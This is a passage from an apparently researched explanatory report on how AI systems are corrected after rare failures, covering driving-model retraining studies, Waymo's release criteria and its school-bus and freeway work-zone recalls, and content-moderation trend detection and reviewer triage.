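World Engine can't find a type of failure that no car has recorded. Repeated rounds of retraining also made the smaller, academic model unstable, which is a concern for any company that wants to run the loop every few weeks. None of the rewards World Engine lists depends on obeying an officer. A car that ignored an officer's raised palm and crossed without hitting anyone could earn the full reward, so a person would have to add a rule about obeying officers.

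### Borrowing rare cases from other cameras

Many rare events are recorded only by a single dashcam, while driving models usually need several views. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the car's movement from the video and generates the missing side and rear views. A generated view can plausibly continue the road and buildings, but it can't recover a cyclist who never appeared in the front camera's footage.

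They retrained NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1 driving model and tested it in simulated rare events:

| Additional training data | Driving score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random drives | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Random drives and real multi-camera recordings of rare events | 0.764 | 0% |
| Random drives and the same events with generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| Generated version plus converted Waymo videos | 0.748 | 5.6% |

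The most useful result is that the generated views worked nearly as well as real ones. But random driving data had already removed most of the collisions, so the rare events account for only the last 11 percentage points of the reduction. Liu and colleagues describe a test on 53 events, but the published rates in every row match a count of 17 or 18 scenes, which would make the last improvement a drop from two collisions to none.

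Adding the Waymo videos raised scores for cyclists, work zones and unusual vehicles, but lowered them at complex intersections. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the Waymo data containing too few scenes in which people or traffic cones direct the cars. Adding rare cases can therefore make a model worse at handling an officer directing traffic if too few of those cases show similar scenes.

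### How much of the loop still needs people

*DTCCL* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for autonomous buses that learns from driver takeovers "without human supervision". Software records each takeover and replays the scene in simulation. It keeps only the cases where the planner fails consistently, to exclude casual interventions. This left 756 cases. The software then creates safe variations of each case, such as by shifting the bus slightly, and unsafe ones, such as by inserting a braking vehicle ahead. The planner learns to represent safe and unsafe versions differently, and to copy the driver's correction in the original and safe versions.

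On more than 2,500 scenes from past takeovers, the planner's score rose from 44.56 to 69.66, compared with 51.53 after retraining directly on the takeovers. The new score is 56% higher than the original planner's and 35% higher than the score from direct retraining, though the paper's abstract gives the second figure as 48.6%.

In Yang and colleagues' system, nobody labels the cases afterwards, but a safety driver still notices each failure and demonstrates what to do. The system's automatic variations also rely on assumptions that a person might question. To reduce clutter, the software can delete road users whose predicted movement doesn't cross the bus's path. It could therefore delete an officer who is signalling the bus through a red light from the kerb, and the variation would then teach the bus to proceed through a red light with no officer there.

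*AutoAgent0* (2026) leaves the driving model unchanged and corrects its decisions on the road. Rules check each planned path for dangers such as collisions. If no path passes, a general AI model chooses a recovery manoeuvre, such as reversing or going around an obstacle, and revises it until it passes the same check. With the driving model SparseDriveV2, success on unfamiliar simulated routes rose from 52.7% to 81.0%. Averaged over familiar and unfamiliar routes, the parts contributed as follows:

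| System | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With rule checks | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With rule checks and better detection | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |

Blocking bad paths prevented most collisions but left some cars stuck. Recovery got those cars moving again, but some collisions returned. Each recovery decision takes seconds, about as long as an answer from a remote agent, so a system like this might take over some of the agents' work. It would still need agents when it finds no acceptable manoeuvre and stops. It also depends on rules that people wrote, and the driving model doesn't improve unless engineers later train it on the system's corrections.

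These systems reduce the work of labelling and inventing variations. People still have to notice failures that break no programmed rule, decide what the car should have done when the answer depends on meaning, and approve the new version for the road.

### Testing a new version before release

Engineers can begin testing a new version by replaying the scenes in which earlier versions failed. They should also test it on clips of officers at other junctions that were kept out of training, since the model may pass the original 200 clips only because it has memorized them. They also need ordinary scenes to check whether the model has lost earlier abilities or brakes needlessly. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes simulating every candidate release on a set of conflicts, some of which Waymo carries over from earlier releases.

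Replaying fixed recordings can create false failures. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, the recorded car behind won't slow down and may drive into it. Closed-loop simulation avoids this as long as the other traffic reacts realistically.

*CriticalScenes* (2026) shows that testing single plans can be misleading. After training on generated dangerous scenes, a model called UniAD planned paths that were on average 1.99 metres from the reference after three seconds, down from 16.77. But when it drove by its own plans in simulation, its collision rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%. Another model, SparseDrive, planned paths slightly further from the reference after training, yet its collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%.

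### Waymo's twelve criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo decides whether a version is ready. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies the same analysis before it enters new service areas, introduces new vehicles or releases software updates that affect safety.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
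| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How likely an attack is to succeed, and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each written requirement has passed its tests |
| Collision avoidance testing | Simulated conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, compared with human drivers |
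| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Driving near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Scenarios with a high potential for injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each reported bug |
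| Risk management | Known risks above "very low", and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | Problems in service, with the option of suspending it |

Each method has an owner, who reports on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders weighs the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. No formula combines the twelve results, and Favarò and colleagues argue that nobody can currently add such different risks into a single number. They say that one failed indicator seldom decides the outcome, although a single event has blocked a release in the past.

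Human judgment also enters earlier, when specialists propose the targets, interpret traffic law, estimate the worst plausible harm from a bug and review selected events. Relying on their flexible judgment is sensible for a problem nobody has measured before. But Waymo doesn't publish the targets in this paper, so outsiders can't tell how it would treat a version that drives better overall but worse around school buses. The people deciding also work for the company that wants to release the software. Waymo has a separate internal team challenge the process, which should help but is not the same as outside review.

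### Limiting the first release

The Safety Board can approve a version with restrictions. Waymo may release it to part of the fleet first, cap its total mileage, or allow more miles in cities where it has more confidence in the car. It can also exclude driving in conditions such as dense fog. Engineers call the permitted roads, weather and other conditions the operational design domain. Regulators may also play a role in setting this domain. In California, Waymo submitted a statement and map of the domain that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had approved in November 2025.

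A staged release can reveal common faults quickly but can miss rare ones. If 5% of Waymo's fleet gets the new version, those cars drive about 200,000 miles a week. Suppose they meet an officer directing traffic once every 2,000 miles, or 100 times a week. A fault that affects one encounter in 20 then has a 99% chance of appearing at least once in the first week, while a fault that affects one in 1,000 has less than a 10% chance.

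### How many clean encounters are enough

The 3/n limit from the random audits applies here too. If the car fails in a share p of encounters, and the encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, that happens when pn ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure. At one encounter per 2,000 miles, that means driving about 6 million miles.

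Waymo's whole fleet drives that far in about a week and a half, but 5% of the fleet needs 30 weeks. Releasing a version cautiously, to a small part of the fleet, therefore slows the collection of evidence about it. For a situation that occurs once per 10 million miles, 3,000 encounters take 30 billion miles, or 144 years at the fleet's current pace. A full year would bring about 21 encounters, and even with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 14%.

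One failure raises the requirement from 3,000 encounters to about 4,740, or 9.5 million miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) analyses the case of a company that blames such a failure on bad luck and asks to keep driving the same version until further driving makes up for it. A company that repairs the fault has a different problem, because the old version of its software drove the earlier test miles.

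By the same arithmetic, claims about deaths require hundreds of millions of miles of driving. *Certified Control* (2021) cites 275 million miles without a fatality as the distance needed to show that a car at least matches human drivers. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) aims for half the human fatality rate, adds a safety factor of two and arrives at 844 million miles. Mileage alone can also mislead. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) points out that a developer could accumulate miles on empty roads, so encounters are the better unit for a specific fault.

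### Why the count restarts

Clean encounters are evidence about the software version that was driving. A material change to that software can affect any skill that shares the altered weights, including skills the engineers didn't intend to change. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires evidence for a reliability claim to come from the same version the claim is about, and notes that frequent updates can make the necessary testing infeasible. If a company retrains its driving model every month, the 5% release from the example will be replaced before it reaches 3,000 encounters.

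Starting from zero each time is probably too strict when a change is small and well contained. For example, correcting a phone number for roadside help gives us no new information about how the car reads hand signals. Statistical methods can carry over some confidence from an earlier version, but the result then depends on how similar the two versions are. Waymo reuses data from earlier releases where it judges their behaviour still relevant, which is another decision for people. It also simulates how the new version would have handled past collisions and near misses.

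### What simulation can and cannot replace

Simulation can produce encounters too rare or dangerous to arrange on a road, and can run the old and new versions through the same scene. A failure in simulation takes little effort to investigate, but a pass is harder to interpret because it depends on the simulator being accurate.

Let δ be the chance that the car passes in simulation but would have failed in the same encounter on the road. Then

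real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + δ

A million clean simulated encounters bring the first term down to about 3 in a million. To estimate δ, engineers compare simulated encounters with real ones. If they compare 300 and find no such mismatch, δ could still be as high as 1%, and the million simulated encounters hardly matter. Showing that δ is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 real comparisons, the same number as before.

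Because those comparisons test the simulator, at least some of them stay useful when the driving model changes. A company might collect them over years and use them for many releases. They become less useful if a new version drives in places where the simulator is less accurate. World Engine's images, for example, get worse as the car moves away from the path in the original recording.

Experts disagree about how far to trust such evidence. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, the robotics professor Missy Cummings objects to companies using simulated data both to build their systems and to validate them. The developer Waabi reports a "realism score" of 99.7% for its simulator, based on comparing how its vehicles drive in simulation and on the road. The argument depends on this kind of comparison, but a similarity score is not the same as δ, because a small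 difference in movement can decide whether the car hits someone.

Koopman told Axios that even the best simulators can't anticipate every random hazard. Simulators are also limited on hazards that everyone anticipates, such as the officer at the red light, because a simulated officer makes only the gestures that designers wrote or a model learned from recordings. A car that passes the test can read those gestures, but a real officer may gesture differently, for example by waving with one hand while holding a coffee in the other.

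## Two corrections that did not hold: school buses and freeway work zones

Waymo has twice released a correction for a rare failure and then had its cars fail again in similar situations. The first, in November 2025, was meant to keep the cars waiting for stopped school buses, and the second, in June 2026, was meant to keep them out of freeway work zones. Federal filings give dates and causes for much of what happened, so we can ask at which step each correction went wrong.

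### How a software update made cars pass school buses

Drivers in Texas, as in other states, must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars also try to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. According to the recall report Waymo later filed with NHTSA, the new predictions meant that the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way.

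Most of the fleet had the new release by mid-September. On 22 September a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and down its whole left side. Waymo dates its first known event to the same day but describes a car that slowed to 5 mph and then went on, so there may have been two events.

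NHTSA learned of the Atlanta case from a media report and opened an inquiry on 17 October. It knew of only one incident, but because Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, it thought there had very likely been others. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, reports that the schools counted 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.

### The November update and the December recall

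Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in these events. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee, which handles problems in service, decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule. Cars received it in stages between 5 and 17 November. With the new software, a car would no longer prioritize making way for another vehicle over waiting for a school bus.

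Waymo wrote to Austin's school district on 5 November to reassure it about the updates. The district counted five more violations after that letter, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that in one case the district described, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

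The five later violations are weak evidence that the update failed, because some cars had not yet received it and still had the fault. The last citation that Waymo linked to the fault dates from 14 November, three days before the rollout ended. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* reports a violation on 1 December, which is stronger evidence because every affected car had the new software by then.

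The district had asked Waymo to stop running its cars at pick-up and drop-off times. On 24 November, NHTSA's defects office emailed the company to ask whether it had done so, had a fix, and planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board decided to issue a recall after looking at data that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The company filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. It made no changes to the cars, which had already been running the corrected software for three weeks.

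Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). To help Waymo collect more data, the district lent a parking lot and seven buses of different makes, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours of testing. A district official later said two or three more violations followed.

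A session like this gives the cars good views of different buses and their lights, which should help the cars recognise them. It is less useful for practising what to do on a wide street in the morning rush, when other drivers are ignoring the bus.

### The wrong answer of 12 January 2026

The best-documented violation involved a person's mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, describes it from video evidence in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

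At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and a turning lane, with no divider, so traffic in both directions had to stop. It was daylight, and conditions were clear and dry.

A Waymo car with nobody in it, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed in the lane to the Waymo car's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

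This failure differed from the one in the autumn. The car stopped and waited until it received an answer, so the November correction may well have been working at the time.

The car sent the agent a factual question, not a request for a decision, but the question combined two facts. "No" could mean either that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. Two separate questions would have made the agent check each fact and shown Waymo which one the agent got wrong.

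The NTSB has not said what the agent saw or why they answered "No". A flashing light can be dark in a single frame, and traffic moving past the bus may have made the scene look normal, but these are guesses. The agent worked in Michigan, so the error can't be blamed on the Philippine centres that Markey criticised.

A single answer may also carry too much weight. Suppose the car's software puts the chance that it faces a school bus with active signals at 90%, and agents get this question wrong 2% of the time. After one "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

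(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

That is much too high when the car could wait a little longer instead. A second "No" from another agent would bring it down to 0.4% if the two agents' mistakes were independent, but they may not be if both agents look at the same poor image. If the car had started at 50%, a single "No" would have brought the chance down to 2%. Waymo has published neither the car's estimate that morning nor the agents' error rate, so we can't tell which example is closer to the real case.

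Two days later, on 14 January, Austin's district reported that another Waymo car had passed a bus, this one on a special-needs route.

### What has happened since January

By September 2026 the NTSB still had not determined a probable cause. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that on 6 November NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when every car had the update. The total number of incidents it identified is not public.

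Waymo linked 12 citations to the original fault, all before the rollout ended. If NHTSA's count includes those 12, a majority after the rollout still means a rough minimum of 13 incidents.

The cars drove more miles after the update than before it, so the higher number of incidents afterwards doesn't mean that the update made things worse. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, or 18 million miles at 2 million miles a week. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026. If the later incidents all happened before March, they occurred within about 12 school weeks, or 36 million miles at perhaps 3 million miles a week. On these assumptions, incidents per mile fell by less than half. If some of the incidents happened later in the year, the fall could have been larger.

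The absence of citations since March is encouraging because that period includes the first months of the new school year. But somebody has to record and pursue a violation for it to lead to a citation. The bus on East Oltorf Street had cameras that film passing vehicles, but not every bus does. Waymo's first known event did not lead to a citation.

| Possible point of failure | Autumn 2025 | 12 January 2026 |
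|---|---|---|
| Perception | Probably sound, since the cars were stopping for the bus | The car was unsure enough to ask |
| Driving decision | Failed: the car moved off to avoid blocking the bus | The car acted on a wrong answer; unknown whether it had grounds to reject it |
| Human advice | No mention of it in Waymo's recall report | Failed: the agent answered "No" |
| Testing | Missed the fault in the August release | Unknown whether Waymo tested the car's response to wrong answers |
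| Release | The fault reached most of the fleet before anyone noticed it | Unknown whether the question to the agent was part of the November update |

The causes of the other violations after 17 November are unknown. If most of them also involved a wrong answer from an agent, the remedy is to change the questions and how Waymo trains its agents. If the cars moved off without sending a question to an agent, the November correction was incomplete.

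### Freeway work zones, April to June 2026

The freeway failures began in Phoenix, where one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. These details come from Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

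Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. SFist (2026) reported that the pause covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami.

Waymo attributed the Bay Area events to one or both of two causes. Some cars may have failed to recognise the work zone, while others may have recognised it and entered anyway to avoid another hazard. These causes need different corrections. Improving recognition requires more examples of cones and signs, but a car that detects the cones and still drives between them has its priorities in the wrong order. The school-bus fault was also one of priorities, because the minor aim of keeping out of the way had overridden a more important one.

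The bus fault appeared with a single release and lasted less than three months, but the freeway recall covers software going back to March 2022, which suggests that weakness had existed for years.

Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June and filed it on 17 June, for 3,871 vehicles. Its first version of the NHTSA filing described the remedy only in general terms. The amended version of 2 July lists these changes:

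- The software recognises freeway work zones better and ranks them above other freeway hazards.
- The car slows down when it detects that it may be in a work zone, and responds better to emergency vehicles there.
- Waymo identifies planned work zones better in advance, to keep cars from entering them.
- Remote assistance can do more for a car that has entered one.

The last two changes only partly make up for what the car can't recognise. Advance information about planned work doesn't help when a crew closes a lane for an urgent repair. Remote assistance may not help a car that has failed to recognise the work zone, because nothing would prompt the car to request it.

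Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, returned to freeways on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June. It has not published the tests it ran in between. A pause protects construction workers, but it also keeps driverless cars out of the work zones that would show whether the correction works. Waymo must therefore have relied on simulation, recordings, closed courses or drives with a person at the wheel, none of which is quite the same as a driverless car encountering a new arrangement of cones at night.

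### The return of the failures in autumn 2026

The closed-lane incidents in Waymo's next recall began just over three months after its cars returned to freeways. Rivers reports that the recall documents list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The last three are probably the ones California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) described, in which three cars entered an active work zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame.

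About a day later, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 came up behind a rolling roadblock. Hogan explains that in a rolling roadblock, the highway patrol weaves slowly across all the lanes with lights on, often to let a crew clear debris or a crash ahead. The Waymo car tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder before officers blocked it. *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) reports that nobody was hurt.

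Hogan did not know what a rolling roadblock was when he first met one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police cars. A driving model may need examples of this manoeuvre. The June correction probably did not supply them, because Waymo said the better response to emergency vehicles applies when the car detects that it may be in a work zone, whereas on Interstate 280 the police cars themselves were closing the road.

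On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The order covers Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV called the cars' freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the Burlingame incident had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrections. Before the cars can return to freeways, Waymo must show that they can safely detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo told ABC News that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

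Waymo then took its cars off all US freeways. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. On 20 November it announced two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where people direct traffic. The correction for intersections had been in the cars since 6 November, but Claims Journal reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy for closed lanes.

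| Possible point of failure | April and May 2026 | October and November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Failed in Phoenix, where cars did not recognise closure signs; possible in the Bay Area | Unknown |
| Driving decision | Possible in the Bay Area, where cars may have put other hazards first | Wrong on Interstate 280, though the car may have misread the scene |
| Human advice | Unknown whether any car asked for help, though the remedy expanded remote assistance in work zones | Unknown whether any car asked for help |
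| Testing | Did not prevent the failures | Did not show that the June correction was incomplete |
| Release | Cars were on Bay Area freeways a month after the Phoenix failures | Cars returned nine days after the first updates; Waymo's criteria are not public |

The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November recall also covered the sixth. Waymo has not said which generation the cars in the autumn incidents used. If some used the sixth, part of the problem may be that they never received the correction or that it worked less well with their different sensors.

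### Why a safe average and a repeated failure can both be true

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers cites alongside the November recalls. When it announced the school-bus recall, the company said it had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Neither the school-bus case nor the work-zone case contradicts these figures.

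An average mostly reflects common situations. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars have 5, and that one in 10,000 human crashes, or 0.01 of the 100, comes from passing a stopped school bus. If Waymo's cars were a hundred times as dangerous as people in that situation, they would have one such crash, and their total would rise from 5 to about 6. The company could still report 94% fewer serious crashes, even though children at bus stops would bear nearly all of the extra risk.

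Crash statistics also leave out violations that end without a collision. Waymo reported no collisions from the original school-bus fault, and none from the eleven closed-lane incidents in the autumn. But eleven incidents are too few to show that such driving is safe. Even if they were independent, the chance of a collision could be as high as 24% per incident at the 95% confidence level. Three happened on the same day, so they were not fully independent, and the evidence is weaker still. Separately, NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026.

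Waymo's cars also run much the same software, so a badly placed row of cones that misleads one car may mislead the next. With human drivers, if one in a hundred would misread the cones, the next driver will most likely get it right. The shared software would explain why seven cars made the same kind of mistake in the Bay Area on one day. A person who notices the first car in a closed lane can keep the rest of the fleet off that road, but Waymo's filing doesn't give the times of the seven mistakes, so it isn't clear whether anyone could have reacted fast enough.

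The average is a good reason to let robotaxis operate, but it doesn't settle whether they should drive in the conditions where they keep failing. California's order treats these questions separately by closing the freeways to Waymo's driverless cars while letting them keep operating on other streets.

Austin's district had asked for a similar limit, on hours instead of roads. The violation at 7:55 on a Monday morning in January shows that Waymo was still running cars at pick-up time, about seven weeks after NHTSA had asked about that request. Waymo could argue that without its cars, more people would travel with human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses. Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning. To judge that argument, we would need to know how often human drivers and Waymo's cars each pass a stopped school bus when they encounter one. Waymo's Safety Board looked at the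 human rate before it decided on the recall, but the recall report includes neither rate.

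## Content moderation: spotting a new trend and sending it to reviewers

Some social media users notice which posts are removed and change their wording or images until new posts stay up. A correction to a moderation model can therefore become outdated sooner because users respond to it. Road crews, by contrast, do not rearrange traffic cones because self-driving cars have learned to recognise them.

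Much of the change is unrelated to evasion. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult. Events can also change the vocabulary very quickly. *No Time Like the Present* (2022), a study of newspaper comments, found that classifiers trained before COVID-19 became much less accurate once people started writing about the pandemic.

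New formats spread by imitation too. *When Rules Fall Short* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a wave of AI-generated TikTok videos in which food takes human form before somebody eats it. The videos can disturb viewers, but no existing rule covered them. Yu and colleagues, who work at TikTok, write that copies of a new video can flood the platform within days.

### Signs of a new trend

User reports can reveal kinds of content that the platform hadn't thought to look for. TikTok's manual search started with user reports and videos that moderators picked out themselves. But people who enjoy the content won't report it, and organised users can report a harmless post thousands of times. So a report is a reason to look at a post, but the number of reports is weak evidence that the post breaks a rule.

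Software can also group similar posts by their embeddings, as engineers do with driving scenes, and detect groups that suddenly grow. Suppose there are 100,000 groups, each averaging four new posts a day. If posts arrive independently, an alarm that goes off when any group gets at least 12 posts in a day will go off by chance about 90 times a day. Raising the threshold to 16 posts reduces this to about once every two days.

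Real posts don't arrive independently; a football match can prompt thousands at once. Most alarms will therefore be about something harmless, and a person has to read a few posts from each group to check. This kind of alarm would probably have caught the 2016 campaign on /pol/ but missed it on Twitter, where the campaign's main hashtag was very rare.

Embeddings of single words can help identify new terms. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini, 2025) uses these embeddings to update lists of slurs, which otherwise become less effective as people adopt new slurs.

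Monitoring a classifier's confidence requires no labels from people, but it can miss a new trend. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on older comments from the Civil Comments dataset and ran it on comments from 2017. Attacks on people's identity had become more common, and the classifier was missing more toxic comments. Yet its average uncertainty rose by only 0.0065 bits, well short of the 0.03 that would have set off an alarm, and a measure of overall change in the text also stayed below its alarm level. The only alarms that went off relied on labels from people.

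Confidence was more useful on DynaHate, a collection of posts that people wrote to fool classifiers. Average uncertainty rose by 0.22 bits there. The method seems to work when new posts differ from the posts the classifier was trained on, but a coded post can look ordinary.

Successful appeals reveal posts that were removed by mistake. If reviewers start to reinstate many posts that software removed under one rule, a banned word may have gained a harmless use. Appeals against removals don't reveal harmful posts that stayed up, since the people who wrote those posts have no reason to complain.

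Users in the EU can take either kind of mistake to an outside body, the Appeals Centre Europe. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026) reports that the centre found the platforms' decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases. Such rulings can show where a platform repeats a mistake, but they probably come too late for a campaign that lasts four days.

Platforms also need random samples, like the random audits of driving logs, to estimate prevalence, the share of all posts that are of a given kind. But random sampling is a poor way to find small trends. If 1,000 of 10 million daily posts belong to a trend, its prevalence is 0.01%, and reviewers would have to read about 30,000 random posts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

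### How TikTok shortened the search

Yu and colleagues timed the manual process in several past cases. Staff took 4.1 days on average to identify a suspicious video. They then took another 7.4 days to decide, with the team responsible for the rules, whether an existing rule covered it. Updating the rules took 14.3 more days.

They then built an AI agent to do most of this work, which goes through four steps:

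1. It checks whether a video might have a certain kind of problem, such as clickbait, judging by the purpose of the rule more than its exact wording.
2. It sets aside videos that existing rules already cover.
3. It groups the remaining videos into variants of known problems and new ones.
4. It drafts a rule for each group, which people then review.

The agent took 0.7 days to find a new problem and human review took 7.0, which cut the total from 25.8 days to 7.7. Faster searching accounts for only 3.4 of the 18.1 days saved, because most of the original time went into deciding what to do about a video after somebody had found it.

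The groups were only moderately accurate, so people still had to check what the agent proposed. On a scale where 0 means random grouping and 1 means perfect agreement with human labels, the best method scored 0.39 for clickbait and 0.47 for disturbing content.

In a live test on clickbait, a classifier trained under the updated rules reduced the share of views going to videos with new problems from 0.0047% to 0.0040%, a 14.9% reduction. Both rates are so low that random variation could matter. Distinguishing the two rates at the 95% confidence level takes about 7 million sampled views for each version, even if the views are independent. Yu and colleagues don't report their sample size.

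### Dividing posts by score

Software can use two thresholds to sort posts by their classifier scores. It removes posts that score above the upper threshold, takes no action on those below the lower one, and sends the rest to reviewers.

Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rules and r the cost of reviewing it. Let A be the cost of removing an acceptable post, and B the cost of leaving a harmful one up. If reviewers always decide correctly, review is the cheapest choice when

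r/B < p < 1 − r/A

Suppose removing an acceptable post is 20 times as bad as using a reviewer's time on one post, and leaving a harmful post up is 50 times as bad. Software should then remove posts whose probability of being harmful is above 0.95, leave up those below 0.02, and send the rest to reviewers. Leaving up a threat of violence is worse than leaving up spam, so different kinds of content need different thresholds.

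When reviewers can't keep up, every review takes time away from another post, which in effect raises r. If r rises fivefold, the range for human review shrinks to between 0.1 and 0.75. Software then removes more posts, and ignores more posts, without human review.

Xin and colleagues set a target for the share of toxic comments to catch (recall) instead of estimating costs. They chose the threshold with the best overall score among those that reached 85% recall on labelled comments.

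A new trend can undermine both methods, because the scores stop matching the real probabilities. If posts written in a new code score 0.01 but half of them are harmful, they fall below the lower threshold and no reviewer sees them. The platform then has to notice the trend through user reports or sudden growth.

### Ten million posts and 5,000 reviews

Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts a day, of which 1,000 belong to a new harmful trend. Its classifier catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of all other posts:

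- Correct flags: 1,000 × 0.80 = 800
- Wrong flags: 9,999,000 × 0.01 = 99,990
- Total: 100,790 flags, of which 0.79% are correct

If reviewers can read 5,000 of the flagged posts, chosen at random, they will find about 40 that belong to the trend (5,000 × 0.0079). The other 960 posts in the trend stay up.

A classifier that caught all 1,000 posts would raise the number reviewers find only from 40 to about 50. Halving the rate of wrong flags instead would raise it to 79. The 80% catch rate is optimistic for a new trend. If the classifier caught 20% of the posts, reviewers would find ten.

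Under the formula and costs used above, a post with a 0.8% chance of being harmful would not be worth reviewing. But the formula includes only the harm from that one post. One example can reveal a trend, so finding the first few is worth far more than the formula's estimate.

Grouping makes use of this. Suppose the flagged posts fall into about 5,040 groups of 20, and each group contains only one kind of post. Reviewers can read one post from nearly every group. They still see about 40 harmful posts, but from each one they can now identify the other 19 in its group.

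Reviewers could also read the most-viewed flagged posts first. Suppose the top 5% of flagged posts get 80% of the views, both within the trend and outside it. Reviewers would again find about 40 harmful posts, but these would account for 80% of the views of the trend's flagged posts.

| How the platform chooses 5,000 posts | Trend posts reviewers see | Share of the trend's posts it can remove | Share of the trend's views it can stop |
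|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the flags | 40 | 4% | 4% |
| One from each group of 20 | 40 | 79% | 79% |
| Most viewed first | 40 | 4% | 64% |

The figures for views are based on the assumption that the platform can predict a post's reach before people see it. If the platform waits until a post is popular, much of the harm has already happened. Ranking by reach also gives too little weight to harm that doesn't depend on a large audience, such as a threat to one person.

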